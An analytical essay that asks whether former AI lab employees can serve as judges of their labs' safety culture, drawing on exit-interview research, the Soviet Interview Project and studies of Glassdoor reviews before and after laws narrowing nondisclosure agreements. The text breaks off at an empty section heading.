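# Former AI lab employees as judges of their labs' safety culture

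## What former employees could add to the measurement of safety culture

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. The term came into wide use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency applied it to the people who ran the plant rather than to the reactor. Researchers and regulators have since applied it to aviation, oil, medicine and road haulage, and more recently to frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot directly observe how these labs treat safety, but former employees have done so, and some of them have described it in public. Their accounts might therefore serve as a standard for checking the scores that outsiders give the labs.

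*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines a strong safety culture as one whose members see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work. Because this definition depends on what members think, a surveyor could ask them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from disasters elsewhere, describes safety culture in a way that is harder to measure with a questionnaire. It argues that culture determines which safety actions people find available, intelligible and legitimate, and that a company cannot install it like a component and expect a predictable drop in risk. Two labs with different cultures could have the same written procedure for delaying a launch. Asking for a delay might be routine at one, while at the other nobody has ever asked for one and a worried engineer would not know how to begin.

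### Why a score needs a criterion

To find out whether a questionnaire measures what it claims to, researchers need a criterion (or anchor), an outside standard to check its scores against. Psychologists, for instance, check a new depression questionnaire against the diagnoses of clinicians who have not seen the answers.

Accidents are the natural criterion for checking a measure of safety culture. *Predicting trucking accidents with truck drivers' safety climate perception across companies* (2024) is an example. It uses a survey that Huang and colleagues ran between 2011 and 2013 at eight American trucking companies, with 7,474 responses. Drivers answered 42 items on a five-point scale, for example on whether the company listens to their ideas about safety, or cares more about their safety than about on-time delivery. They also reported how many accidents they had had in the past year, and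 the study uses the 42 answers to predict that number. One weakness is that the same driver supplies both the score and the accident count, and a driver who has just crashed may think worse of the company for it. An insurer's claims records would be a better criterion, and since the accidents did happen, someone could in principle obtain those records.

No AI lab has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that a good safety culture should prevent, so safety culture surveys can't be checked against one, and nobody wants to wait for one to happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about risk management in general. Older high-risk industries improved step by step by learning from accidents, but that may not be possible where the harm could be irreversible or global.

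Reuters, in *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026), refers to lesser incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which safety controls failed or experimental systems behaved unexpectedly. But counting incidents is an unreliable way to judge safety culture, because outsiders often learn of an incident only when the lab discloses it. A lab that looks hard for problems and discloses them will have a longer list than one that does neither, so a better safety culture could easily produce a higher count.

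Current scores rely on material other than former employees' accounts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, grading nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assign the grades using public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey that companies answer about themselves. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who, like the institute, have strong worries about advanced AI.

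Former employees (leavers) look like promising witnesses. Unlike outside experts, they sat in the meetings where safety conflicted with launch dates. Current employees (stayers) see the same things, but leavers are freer to describe them because the employer no longer pays their salary or decides their promotions.

The economist Albert Hirschman offers terms for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who dislike where an organisation is heading can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty keeps some of them complaining when they could go. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality tend to be both the best complainers and the first to leave, so exit can drain an organisation of its critics. He also saw that when an organisation's output affects everybody, people who leave are still affected and have reason to keep arguing from outside. That fits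 an AI researcher who fears what a former employer may build. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asks staff to use both exit and voice, by objecting loudly inside and sometimes by quitting and speaking up. He thinks this works partly because companies fear they will struggle to keep and hire people.

### Three jobs for a leaver

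A former employee could report a particular event, rate the culture, or represent part of the workforce. Public debate tends to confuse these roles, as a recent resignation shows. In October 2026 David Robinson published an essay in the Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its preparedness framework (its policy on severe risks from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next without the care he believes necessary. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both statements could be true, since a company can sometimes pause and still take less care than Robinson thinks necessary.

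A reader could take the essay as evidence of what happened at those launches, as a judgment of the company, or as a sign of what OpenAI's safety staff think. Each reading would need different support.

Former employees can testify in their own words to particular events or conditions they witnessed. Their testimony needs corroboration, such as a date, a document, another person who was in the room, or the company's answer on the specific point. One witness can be enough. If a former employee says managers cut a test short before a launch, and records confirm the account, it hardly matters whether that person was typical of the staff, or angry. It is harder to judge a company's culture from such events, because any large company has bad weeks, and even a well-documented list of them leaves out the launches that somebody delayed.

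Scoring a lab's safety culture requires ratings, which are scores given on a fixed scale in answer to a fixed question. "Broken" is not a rating, because one former employee might use the word for something milder, and another might see the same things and think them normal in a fast-growing company. For former employees' ratings to serve as a criterion, each lab needs several raters, and every rater has to answer the same questions about a stated period. Raters from the same lab must also agree with each other more than with raters from other labs, or their ratings reflect differences between the raters rather than between the labs. Raters also need a basis for comparison. In the trucking survey, drivers were asked whether their company gives safety a higher priority than other truck companies do, and a driver who has only worked for one company can mostly only guess.

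Even well-made ratings by former employees would be a weak test of an outside index, because both measures are noisy and there are few labs. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that is not noise, and the expected correlation between two measures can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If, for illustration, the ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the index 0.8, an index that captured exactly the same culture as the ratings would correlate with them at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4). With nine companies, the number the Future of Life Institute grades, a correlation must reach about 0.67 before a conventional significance test can distinguish it from zero. An index whose only flaw was ordinary noise would therefore fail the test about half the time.

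Former employees' accounts are hardest to use as evidence about part of the workforce, because this means drawing conclusions about people who have said nothing. Estimating the prevalence of a view or experience, meaning how common it is in the whole workforce, requires knowing how many people left, how many of those were asked, which teams they came from, and how many people stayed. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a government-commissioned report whose co-author said that the level of concern was difficult to overstate, but that description could apply whether half of a workforce was concerned or only a vocal twentieth.

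Even the number of people who work on safety at AI labs is disputed. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column in Mint, cited an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles because the labs would not give figures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but still gave no figures, and Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. If the estimate is even roughly right, the views of a dozen critics from safety teams are weak evidence of what the other 97% think. Those critics may still be the best people to ask. Survey researchers use the term "key informant" for someone chosen to report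 on an organisation because their position let them see what matters, rather than because they are a typical member. Someone who oversaw 12 safety reports clearly qualifies.

### The missing ratings

As of late October 2026, nobody appears to have published ratings of AI labs' safety culture by their former staff. Employer-review sites such as Glassdoor collect star ratings from former employees, but on matters like pay and management. The closest thing to a proper instrument is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to raise concerns. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University and invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take it. It covers awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. To keep impostors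 out, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI tells them that it does not compare or rank companies, so making an employer look better or worse achieves nothing. This is sensible if the aim is candour, but it also means that the results, when AIWI publishes them, will not show whether one lab's culture is better than another's, as a criterion for lab scores must.

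Stelling and colleagues include risk culture in their scores for 12 AI companies, but they score published safety policies and acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. The percentages deserve little weight because "AI workers" may include people outside frontier labs, and because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the headline overstates the result. The poll also asked respondents about their own silence and did not ask them to rate their employer.

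### Four threats to leavers' accounts

If someone built the missing instrument, its first problem would be selection bias, the error that arises when the people heard from differ from those not heard from. Most people do not leave a lab, and those who do leave for better pay, a start-up or a sick parent as well as over safety. Of those who leave, only a few speak in public, presumably those with the most to say. Robinson left and spoke publicly, but a colleague who left contentedly in the same month to join a university would probably never make the news.

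Contracts can silence people who would otherwise speak. A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing specified information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the employer, even with public facts. Both have appeared at AI labs. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute faults Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement while having a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper. When a lab's former employees say nothing, researchers therefore can't tell from their silence whether they were happy with the lab or are bound by a contract.

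Former employees who lost an argument or a job have a motive to remember the lab as worse than it was, while those who still hold shares and have friends there have a motive to remember it kindly. Leavers also acquire new interests. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused lab, asserting, according to Mint, that OpenAI had become too commercial. He was extremely well placed to judge OpenAI, but he was also about to compete with it, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced his judgment.

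A former employee's knowledge of a lab goes out of date as the lab changes, and labs rewrite policies and replace managers quickly. In the half-year between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Some of that movement may come from the grading, because the panel gained a member. A person who left in 2024 can describe the lab accurately as it was then, but anyone who uses that account to check a 2026 score may mistake a change in the lab for an error in the score.

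Surveys of current staff also suffer from selection bias, because they miss everyone who left. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the standard explanation in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. Over time, this process of attraction, selection and attrition makes the staff more alike, so a survey of them collects the opinions of people the organisation suits.

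In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 40 worry about its safety culture. Over a year, 20 of the worried employees and 5 of the others leave. Worried employees then make up 80% of the leavers but only about 27% of the 75 who stay. Even if everyone answers honestly, surveying only the leavers would overstate the original 40%, and surveying only the stayers would understate it. The lab's staff surveys would show worry falling by a third over the year, even though nobody had changed their mind.

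## Exit interviews and Soviet emigrants: two earlier attempts to learn from people who left

Researchers have faced the hypothetical lab's problem, that leavers and stayers hold different views, in two real settings. Industrial psychologists have studied exit interviews, in which employers ask departing staff why they are leaving, and mostly concluded that the interviews yield poor answers. In the 1980s, a team of American social scientists questioned emigrants from the Soviet Union about ordinary life there. The Soviet project did better, even though its witnesses seemed less reliable, largely because its designers assumed the answers would be biased and built in ways to estimate how much.

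### What people tell the employer they are leaving

Employers hold exit interviews to learn what is wrong in time to stop other people leaving. In 1969, Lefkowitz and Katz tested whether leavers give the same reasons when asked again later, by comparing exit interviews with a follow-up questionnaire. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*, describe the agreement between the two as weak. In the interviews, leavers appeared to have held back information and opinions and given reasons that sounded more acceptable than the real ones. Hinrichs in 1975 and Feinberg and Jeppeson in 2000 also reported distorted answers, as have researchers outside the United States.

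Weak agreement between the two answers shows only that at least one of them is wrong. An employee who blames the salary in June and the manager in December may have been polite in June, or may have come to blame the manager after six months of retelling the story to sympathetic friends. The reason to distrust the June answer is that departing staff tend to describe their work too favourably, and they have an incentive to, since they may want a reference or even their old job back. Such incentives weaken with time, though a former AI lab employee who still holds shares may have reason to speak well of the lab for years.

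The choice of interviewer makes this worse. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had had an exit interview. The direct supervisor conducted four out of five of these interviews, and about 60% took place on the last or second-to-last working day. This is a very poor way to learn that someone left because of their supervisor.

The survey also suggests that exit interviews affect what leavers do afterwards. People who had one reported more attachment to their former employer and less willingness to complain about it, apparently because they felt they had been treated more fairly as they left. König and colleagues recommend that employers use the interview to leave a good last impression. They can't show that the interviews caused the goodwill, because they surveyed people only once, recruited them through personal contacts and social networks, and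 found that the chance of having an interview depended on how the person had resigned. They had expected employers to favour people who resign graciously, and such people may have had less to complain about anyway. Under either explanation, an employer's exit interviews are less reliable as evidence, because they either soften the critics or miss the angriest of them.

Personnel files are no substitute for the accounts of people who left. In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Campion (1991) compared accounts of one year's departures from a university, drawn from 325 former employees, 568 supervisors, 418 replacements and the personnel files, and judged the university's own records deficient.

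Even perfectly frank exit interviews leave out the people who stayed. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compares two methods within the same population of hospital nurses over one year. In the exit interviews, nurses who were resigning gave their main reasons in their own words. In the panel study, researchers followed nurses over time, recorded who resigned, and compared them with those who remained. The exit interviews had no comparison group and no measurements from before the resignations, and the paper concludes that the causes they suggested were too simple and would mislead managers. The panel study was more informative, but its results were harder to turn into advice.

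A made-up example shows how leaving out the nurses who stayed can change the conclusion. A hospital employs 200 nurses, and 50 resign. In exit interviews, 30 of the 50 blame night shifts and 10 blame having no say in how their ward runs, so the managers spend their money on the rota. But of the 150 who stay, 90 also resent night shifts, which is the same 60%, and only 6 complain of having no say. Nurses who resent night shifts are therefore no more likely to resign than the others (25% of each group do), while 10 of the 16 who feel they have no say resign.

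A complaint shared by people who left and people who stayed doesn't explain who leaves, so a manager who wants fewer resignations can set it aside. But someone who wants to know what the hospital is like should take it very seriously, because people who made opposite decisions agree on it. Similarly, a former lab employee's complaint about rushed safety testing would mean more if the people who stayed made it too, and a researcher can only find that out by asking both groups the same question.

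### The Soviet Interview Project

After the Second World War, American researchers could not go to the Soviet Union to ask its citizens how they lived. Instead, the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, which ran in the early 1950s with money from the US Air Force, questioned people in displaced-persons camps in occupied Europe who had chosen not to go home. Almost 3,000 of them filled in a long questionnaire, and others gave life histories. There was reason to doubt their accounts, because the war had disrupted most respondents' lives in the Soviet Union ten or more years earlier and all of them hoped to stay in the West. Yet according to Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, the results held up when the Soviet government released large amounts of new data and opened its borders to foreign visitors in the mid-1950s.

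The economist James Millar directed the successor, the Soviet Interview Project. By 1986 more than 100,000 Soviet emigrants had reached the United States, most of them Jewish, because Jews had the best chance of being allowed to leave. With help from resettlement agencies, the project's survey organisation listed the recent arrivals and found 33,618 eligible people, aged 21 to 70, who had arrived between January 1979 and the spring of 1982. It drew a random sample, balanced by education, nationality, region and size of home city. Between March 1983 and January 1984 its interviewers completed 2,793 usable interviews, a response rate of 79%.

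Such a high rate depended on secrecy. The most common reason for refusing was fear of harming relatives still in the Soviet Union. Interviewers therefore detached every page that could identify the respondent while the respondent watched, and posted those pages separately to Canada, where the project kept the link between names and answers. The team also argued about whether to use emigrants as interviewers. Emigrants would catch subtleties in the Russian, but respondents who had spent their lives avoiding informers might not open up to an emigrant they didn't know. The team accepted emigrants only if they had arrived too early to be on the list themselves.

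#### Fixing the period

The project's best-known device is the last normal period, which Gur Ofer and Aaron Vinokur had first used with Soviet emigrants in Israel. Applying to emigrate usually changed a Soviet citizen's life sharply, so a person describing the months afterwards would be describing an applicant's life. The interviewer asked for the month and year of the application, then whether plans to leave had changed the respondent's life even before that, and if so when. The interviewer marked the five years before the earlier date on a chart of the respondent's life, and went back to the chart whenever an answer seemed to drift outside those years. Millar, Anderson and colleagues (1992), in *Soviet Interview Project, 1979-1985*, describe the aim as confining the answers to the time before emigration became a significant issue for the respondent.

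Most respondents were recalling events from two to five years earlier. To test how reliable these memories were, the team used 192 cases in which two members of one household were both in the sample. Interviewers saw them at the same time or one straight after the other so that they could not compare notes. Married couples agreed closely on the size of their home, household spending and the spouse's earnings. They also tended to agree on how satisfied they had been, which surprised the team more. But couples have years to settle on a shared version of the past, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

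#### Asking what happened

Most questions were about the respondent's own life rather than Soviet society. Interviewers asked about hours worked, square metres of housing and how often the respondent ate meat. When they asked for a judgment, it was about the respondent's own housing or job. Donna Bahry, a political scientist on the project, likewise studied political behaviour because people can recall joining a protest more easily than how they felt about the government.

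Concrete questions can fail too. Interviewers asked respondents whether they had attended an unofficial art show, poetry reading or concert, and about 20% said they had been to an unofficial art show. The interviewers reported that some people had missed the word "unofficial" and were talking about ordinary exhibitions. Bahry dropped the item from her measure of dissent.

#### Sorting people by why they left

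The first worry about the sample was that people who had left a country would disparage it. The team asked respondents why they had left and allowed more than one reason. Family or friends came up in 48% of cases, religious or ethnic reasons in 46%, political reasons in 43% and economic ones in 27%. The team also asked who in the family had decided to leave. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their old standard of living from 1 (very satisfied) to 4 (very dissatisfied). The average was 2.51 for those who had made the decision themselves, 2.42 for those who had shared in it and 2.20 for those who had gone along with it. The order was the same for housing, jobs, medical care and the supply of goods.

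This is a clever way to estimate a bias that nobody can observe directly. The followers are the people in the sample most like those who stayed, so the gap between them and the decision-makers gives a rough idea of how much wanting to leave affects people's judgments, or how much an unhappy life makes them want to leave. The gap is real but modest, and part of it is probably due to age, since older people were more satisfied with almost everything and may also have been more likely to follow their children abroad. The comparison Millar published with Elizabeth Clayton does not separate the effect of age from the effect of choosing to leave.

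Another political scientist on the project, Brian Silver, tested whether emigrants' lives in America distorted their memories of Soviet life. Those who were happier in America did remember Soviet conditions as worse, but only very slightly. On a satisfaction scale from −2 to +2, a large difference in present happiness (one standard deviation) went with a difference of 0.05.

#### Checking against Soviet figures

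Soviet official statistics gave the team a check that owed nothing to the emigrants' goodwill. Paul Gregory, an economist on the project, compared averages in the sample with official figures for matters the team had not used to balance the sample:

| | Official figure | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Urban housing space per person (square metres) | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Hours worked per week | 40.6 | 40.0 |
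| Family size | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Share employed | 71.0% | 69.5% |

The match shows that the emigrants remembered such facts well and had lived much like other city dwellers. It can't show that their opinions were typical, because the Soviet government published no honest figures on opinions. Bahry found partial checks for political activity. Among white-collar workers under 35, for example, 52% of the emigrants had belonged to the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, compared with 54% of the same generation in the Harvard interviews three decades earlier.

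When the team had no outside figure for comparison, it sometimes reasoned from the emigrants' likely bias. Fewer than 30% of the emigrants had read samizdat, the illegal underground literature, during their last normal period, and some had to ask what the word meant. People who emigrate should be more likely than their neighbours to have read it, so the share among the general population was presumably even lower. If researchers know the direction of a group's bias, they can use an unrepresentative group to set an upper limit on the true figure, though not to find the figure itself.

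#### What the emigrants said

The Soviet emigrants were much less hostile than the researchers had expected. Some 59.2% said they had been very or somewhat satisfied with their standard of living, and only 14.4% had been very dissatisfied. Two-thirds had been satisfied with their housing. Fewer than 2% had taken part in a protest or a job action, while nearly 20% had been leaders or activists in officially approved organisations such as parents' committees. Their criticism was also selective. More than half had been very dissatisfied with the supply of goods, and 59% took the most extreme position available in favour of private farming, yet 52% took the most extreme position in favour of free state medical care. Such mixed answers would be unusual from people who were simply settling a score.

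The emigrants who had done best complained most, which is awkward for anyone who relies on ratings. Professionals rated their standard of living higher, relative to other Soviet citizens, than blue-collar workers rated theirs, but were less satisfied with it. The Harvard interviewers had found the reverse among the refugees of the early 1950s, with the young and well educated relatively supportive of the system. Millar and Clayton suggest that respondents were comparing themselves with different standards. If the same happens with safety, a lab that recruits people who care a great deal about it could get worse ratings from former employees than a careless lab whose staff never expected much.

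Project members ran all of these tests on their own data, and they warned against reading the percentages as estimates for the Soviet population. Millar and colleagues thought the emigrants could at best represent adult Europeans in large and medium-sized Soviet cities. They trusted the survey mainly for relationships, such as whether satisfaction falls as education rises, because a skewed sample can get those right even when it misstates the overall level of satisfaction.

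### The same devices at an AI lab

Each device translates into a question that an interviewer could put to a former lab employee. The wording here is only a sketch.

| Device | Question for a former lab employee |
|---|---|
| Last normal period | When did you first think seriously about leaving? Had your work already changed by then because of it? Please answer the rest for the year before the earlier date. |
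| Concrete experience | On the last launch you worked on, how many days did the safety testers have with the final model? Did anybody ask for a delay, and what happened? |
| Reasons for leaving | Why did you leave, and who made the decision? |
| Present circumstances | How happy are you in your current job, and does your employer compete with the lab? |
| Second witness | The launch question again, put separately to someone else who worked on the same launch. |
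| Bias as a ceiling | Did you ever see the lab penalise somebody for raising a safety concern? |
| Outside figures | How many people on your team worked full time on safety in your last month? |

The question about reasons is probably the most valuable of these. The lab equivalent of the emigrant who merely followed is someone who left for reasons that had little to do with their opinion of the lab, such as the end of a fixed-term contract or a partner's new job in another city. If these people describe the launches the same way as those who resigned over safety, grievance is unlikely to explain the description.

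The last normal period needs more care. The Soviet version ended in the month before the respondent's life changed. An employee who resigns over a launch may decide to leave during the weeks of the launch, so a strict cut-off would exclude the event that matters most. The interviewer should collect that event separately, as testimony, and keep it out of the ratings. Five years is also far too long a period for companies that change so quickly, and many leavers won't have been there that long.

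Contracts make concrete questions harder for former lab employees to answer. The Soviet emigrants feared for their relatives, but they had not signed agreements to keep quiet about their flats. A nondisclosure agreement would typically cover a fact such as how many days a team had to test an unreleased model. A verdict without details reveals no secrets, though it may break a non-disparagement clause. Contracts also weaken the ceiling argument, which assumes that respondents would report a penalty if they had seen one. If only 5% of people bound by such contracts mention a penalty, that figure can't be treated as an upper limit.

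Small samples are an even bigger problem. The Soviet team had 897 decision-makers and 207 followers, enough to detect a gap of 0.31 on a four-point scale. Suppose 40 former employees of one lab, 30 who left by choice and 10 who left through circumstances, answered a question on the same scale. If their answers varied as much as the emigrants' did, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus 0.6, so a gap of 0.31 could not be distinguished from chance.

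Small numbers also make anonymity harder to protect, and sending the names to Canada can't fix that. Nobody could have identified a Leningrad engineer from the size of her flat. But an account of the final week of testing before a particular launch may fit only two or three people, and their old managers would recognise the author at once. The team studying Soviet emigrants blurred details such as unusual occupations when they might identify somebody. A researcher studying a lab would have to blur the details that make the answers useful.

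Researchers have almost no outside statistics to check former lab employees' accounts against. No government publishes an AI lab's testing hours, and the labs would not say how many people work on safety. Researchers could use published safety reports to confirm a launch date or that a particular test took place, which would help catch simple errors of memory. There is also no equivalent of the resettlement agencies, which knew nearly everyone who had arrived. Without a list of people who left, researchers can't calculate a response rate or work out weights that might correct for those who don't reply.

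The hardest problem is that ratings used as a criterion for lab scores have to compare levels between labs, while the researchers who interviewed Soviet emigrants could settle for relationships within one sample. A bias that was the same at every lab would cancel out, but there is little reason to expect that, since labs recruit different people, use different exit agreements and lose different shares of their staff over safety. Researchers could limit the comparison to people who left two labs for similar reasons in the same year, but there might be only three or four of them.

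## Employer reviews before and after laws that narrowed nondisclosure agreements

Interviewers of former lab employees need to know how much the contracts those employees signed have softened their answers. Nobody seems to have measured this at an AI lab, but economists have measured a similar effect among American employers in general. In 2019 and 2020, three states barred employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) reports that workers' public reviews of their employers then became harsher, as one would expect if the agreements had been holding back criticism. A 2022 working paper by the same economists, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, explains the method in detail.

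### Three laws and 3.9 million reviews

California's law, in effect since January 2019, bars employers from making a job, raise or bonus depend on a promise to keep quiet about unlawful acts at work. It also covers agreements that workers had already signed. New Jersey's law took effect in March 2019 and covers only claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. The Illinois law of January 2020 covers unlawful employment practices more generally, but only in new contracts whose terms the employer imposes. All three protect workers from retaliation for speaking up, but none covers disclosure of trade secrets or criticism of lawful conduct.

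The reviews come from Glassdoor, where current and former employees anonymously give an employer one to five stars and describe the pros and cons separately. Reviewers can omit their job title and location. Sockin and colleagues used 3.9 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021. Glassdoor does not record who has signed a nondisclosure agreement, so they took the share of workers with one in each industry from a 2017 survey of 33,000 people by the salary-information site Payscale. The share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The data can't cleanly separate nondisclosure agreements from non-disparagement clauses, which often appear in the same document, so the results concern both.

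Simply comparing industries would be misleading. Ratings are higher where nondisclosure agreements are more common, but that could be because the agreements hide bad news or because industries such as finance pay well and treat people better.

The new laws help to separate the two explanations. Suppose ratings fall in California's finance industry after January 2019. Something other than the law might be responsible, such as the higher minimum wage or the new harassment rules introduced at about the same time, so the economists subtract the change in Californian industries where fewer workers have signed agreements, such as construction. Ratings in finance and construction may also have been diverging nationwide, so they subtract the change in the gap between the two in the other states. The remaining fall is their estimate of the law's effect. They also compare each firm's reviews in a state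 with the same firm's other reviews there, so the estimate does not depend on some firms being nicer to work for than others.

The working paper estimates that a law narrowing nondisclosure agreements lowers an industry's ratings by 0.270 stars multiplied by the share of workers who have an agreement. At the average share of about 0.6, ratings fall by 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48.

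This is the best available estimate of how much nondisclosure agreements inflate a firm's reputation, mainly because it relies on a change in the law rather than on differences between firms that do and don't use them. The legal scholars Hoffman and Lampmann wrote in 2019 that a proper test would need a legal system that stopped enforcing such agreements, and that no one yet had one to study.

### What workers wrote afterwards

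The published results are slightly stronger than those in the working paper. The 2026 figures below come from *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, the research institute that employs Sojourner.

| Change after the laws | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | down 4.7% | down about 6% |
| Reviews that mention harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
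| Length of the "cons" section | up 8% | up about 8% |
| Length of the "pros" section | no clear change | no change |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |

In the working paper, one-star reviews became 16% more likely after the laws and five-star reviews 14.5% less likely. Among people who reviewed more than once, the same person's ratings fell by 11%, so some had probably been softening their earlier reviews. But first-time reviewers make up 91% of the sample and account for most of the overall fall in ratings.

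Harassment explains little of the fall in ratings. Only 1.9% of reviews mention it, and the laws raised that share by about 0.4 percentage points. Even if every one of those extra reviews had dropped from five stars to one, they would explain less than 0.02 of the 0.16 stars. Some of the rest may come from other unlawful conduct, such as unpaid wages. But ratings for career opportunities, pay, work-life balance and senior management fell too, and the rating for "culture and values", Glassdoor's closest measure of safety culture, fell by 0.12 stars. Many workers probably had only a vague idea of what their contracts forbade and became bolder in general when they heard about the laws. News coverage of nondisclosure agreements does explain 20–30% of the effect.

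Harsher reviews could also mean that employers had started to behave worse. Sockin and colleagues can't rule this out, because they can't see when the events in a review happened. They think this is unlikely, since workers can report an old grievance at any time and employers have less reason to misbehave when they can't enforce silence. Research on similar laws supports their view. According to *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a 2026 draft, workplace conditions improved after states restricted the agreements, and employers filled vacancies faster.

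The estimate draws on 3.9 million reviews but depends on the laws of only three states, which makes it less secure. Seven other states passed narrower laws at about the same time, typically covering only sexual harassment, and the economists counted them among the comparison states. At average coverage, ratings fell by 0.22 stars in California and 0.08 in Illinois, and did not fall in New Jersey. Ratings fell more where the laws were broader, but the result depends heavily on California. As a check, the economists assigned the three starting dates to randomly chosen states 500 times, and in 5% of these trials the estimated fall was larger than the one for the real laws. In addition, 41% of reviews give no location. When the economists assigned some of these reviews to the firm's most likely state, the estimated fall shrank by up to a quarter.

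### Which employers gain from silence

In the published paper, the agreements did not raise every employer's rating by the same amount, so they can distort comparisons between employers. The Upjohn Institute reports that the drop in ratings after the laws came mainly at firms that already had low ratings. The working paper had reported nearly the opposite, that the laws made reviews more negative at firms with above-average ratings, so this finding deserves less confidence than the overall drop.

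In both versions, the ratings of firms in the same market spread further apart after the laws. In the working paper, the gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles widened by 13%. The standard deviation rose by only 3%, and the economists urge caution about that figure because the standard deviation was already unsteady before the laws.

If silencing former employees raises the worst employers' ratings most, nondisclosure agreements at AI labs would push the labs' ratings closer together. The noise in the ratings would stay the same, so even a good outside index would correlate less well with what former employees say. The agreements also hurt good employers, because job seekers can't tell whether an employer's staff are happy or silenced. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* argues that job seekers therefore heavily discount a lack of negative information where the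 agreements are common. People who judge labs from outside should apply the same discount to a lab with few public critics.

### Who volunteers and who hides

Workers who criticise an employer often hide details that could identify them. In an earlier study of Glassdoor, *What's the Inside Scoop?* (2020), Sockin and Sojourner found that reviewers were more likely to hide their job title or location when the review was negative, when they still worked at the firm and when the firm was small. These patterns also held across reviews by the same person, so they don't simply reflect secretive people having worse jobs. Job seekers rated reviews less helpful when the author hid these details. Sockin had worked at Glassdoor, but according to the paper, the company had no control over the manuscript.

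The working paper found that reviewers hid their job titles in 16% of reviews with three stars or fewer, and that the laws cut this share by 3.6 percentage points, or 23%. The drop was larger for reviews that mentioned harassment. Glassdoor had changed its review form at the end of 2018, just before California's law took effect, but concealment dropped similarly in all states and industries, so comparing changes across them should remove most of the form's effect.

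On Glassdoor, people who volunteer a review without being prompted seem to rate their employers too favorably, contrary to the usual assumption that volunteers are the angriest. The site stops people who have read many reviews from reading more until they write one, and Sockin and Sojourner cite 2018 work by Marinescu and colleagues showing that this group gives lower ratings than other reviewers. The same may not be true of former lab employees who write newspaper essays, because an essay under one's own name takes far more conviction than an anonymous review. But the finding does suggest that a researcher who contacted every former employee would not necessarily hear milder views than those of the public critics.

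Evidence on how current and former employees rate the same firm is much thinner. Glassdoor records whether reviewers still work at the firm they review, and 54% did. Sockin and his co-authors used this to study who feels free to speak, not to compare the two groups' scores. After the laws, ratings by current employees fell more than ratings by former employees. This would make sense if current employees had been holding back more because they had a job to lose, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence that former employees speak more freely is that current employees hide their identities more. Even a direct comparison of scores would not show which group was more accurate, because unhappy people are more likely to leave.

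### Complaints, inspections and later misconduct

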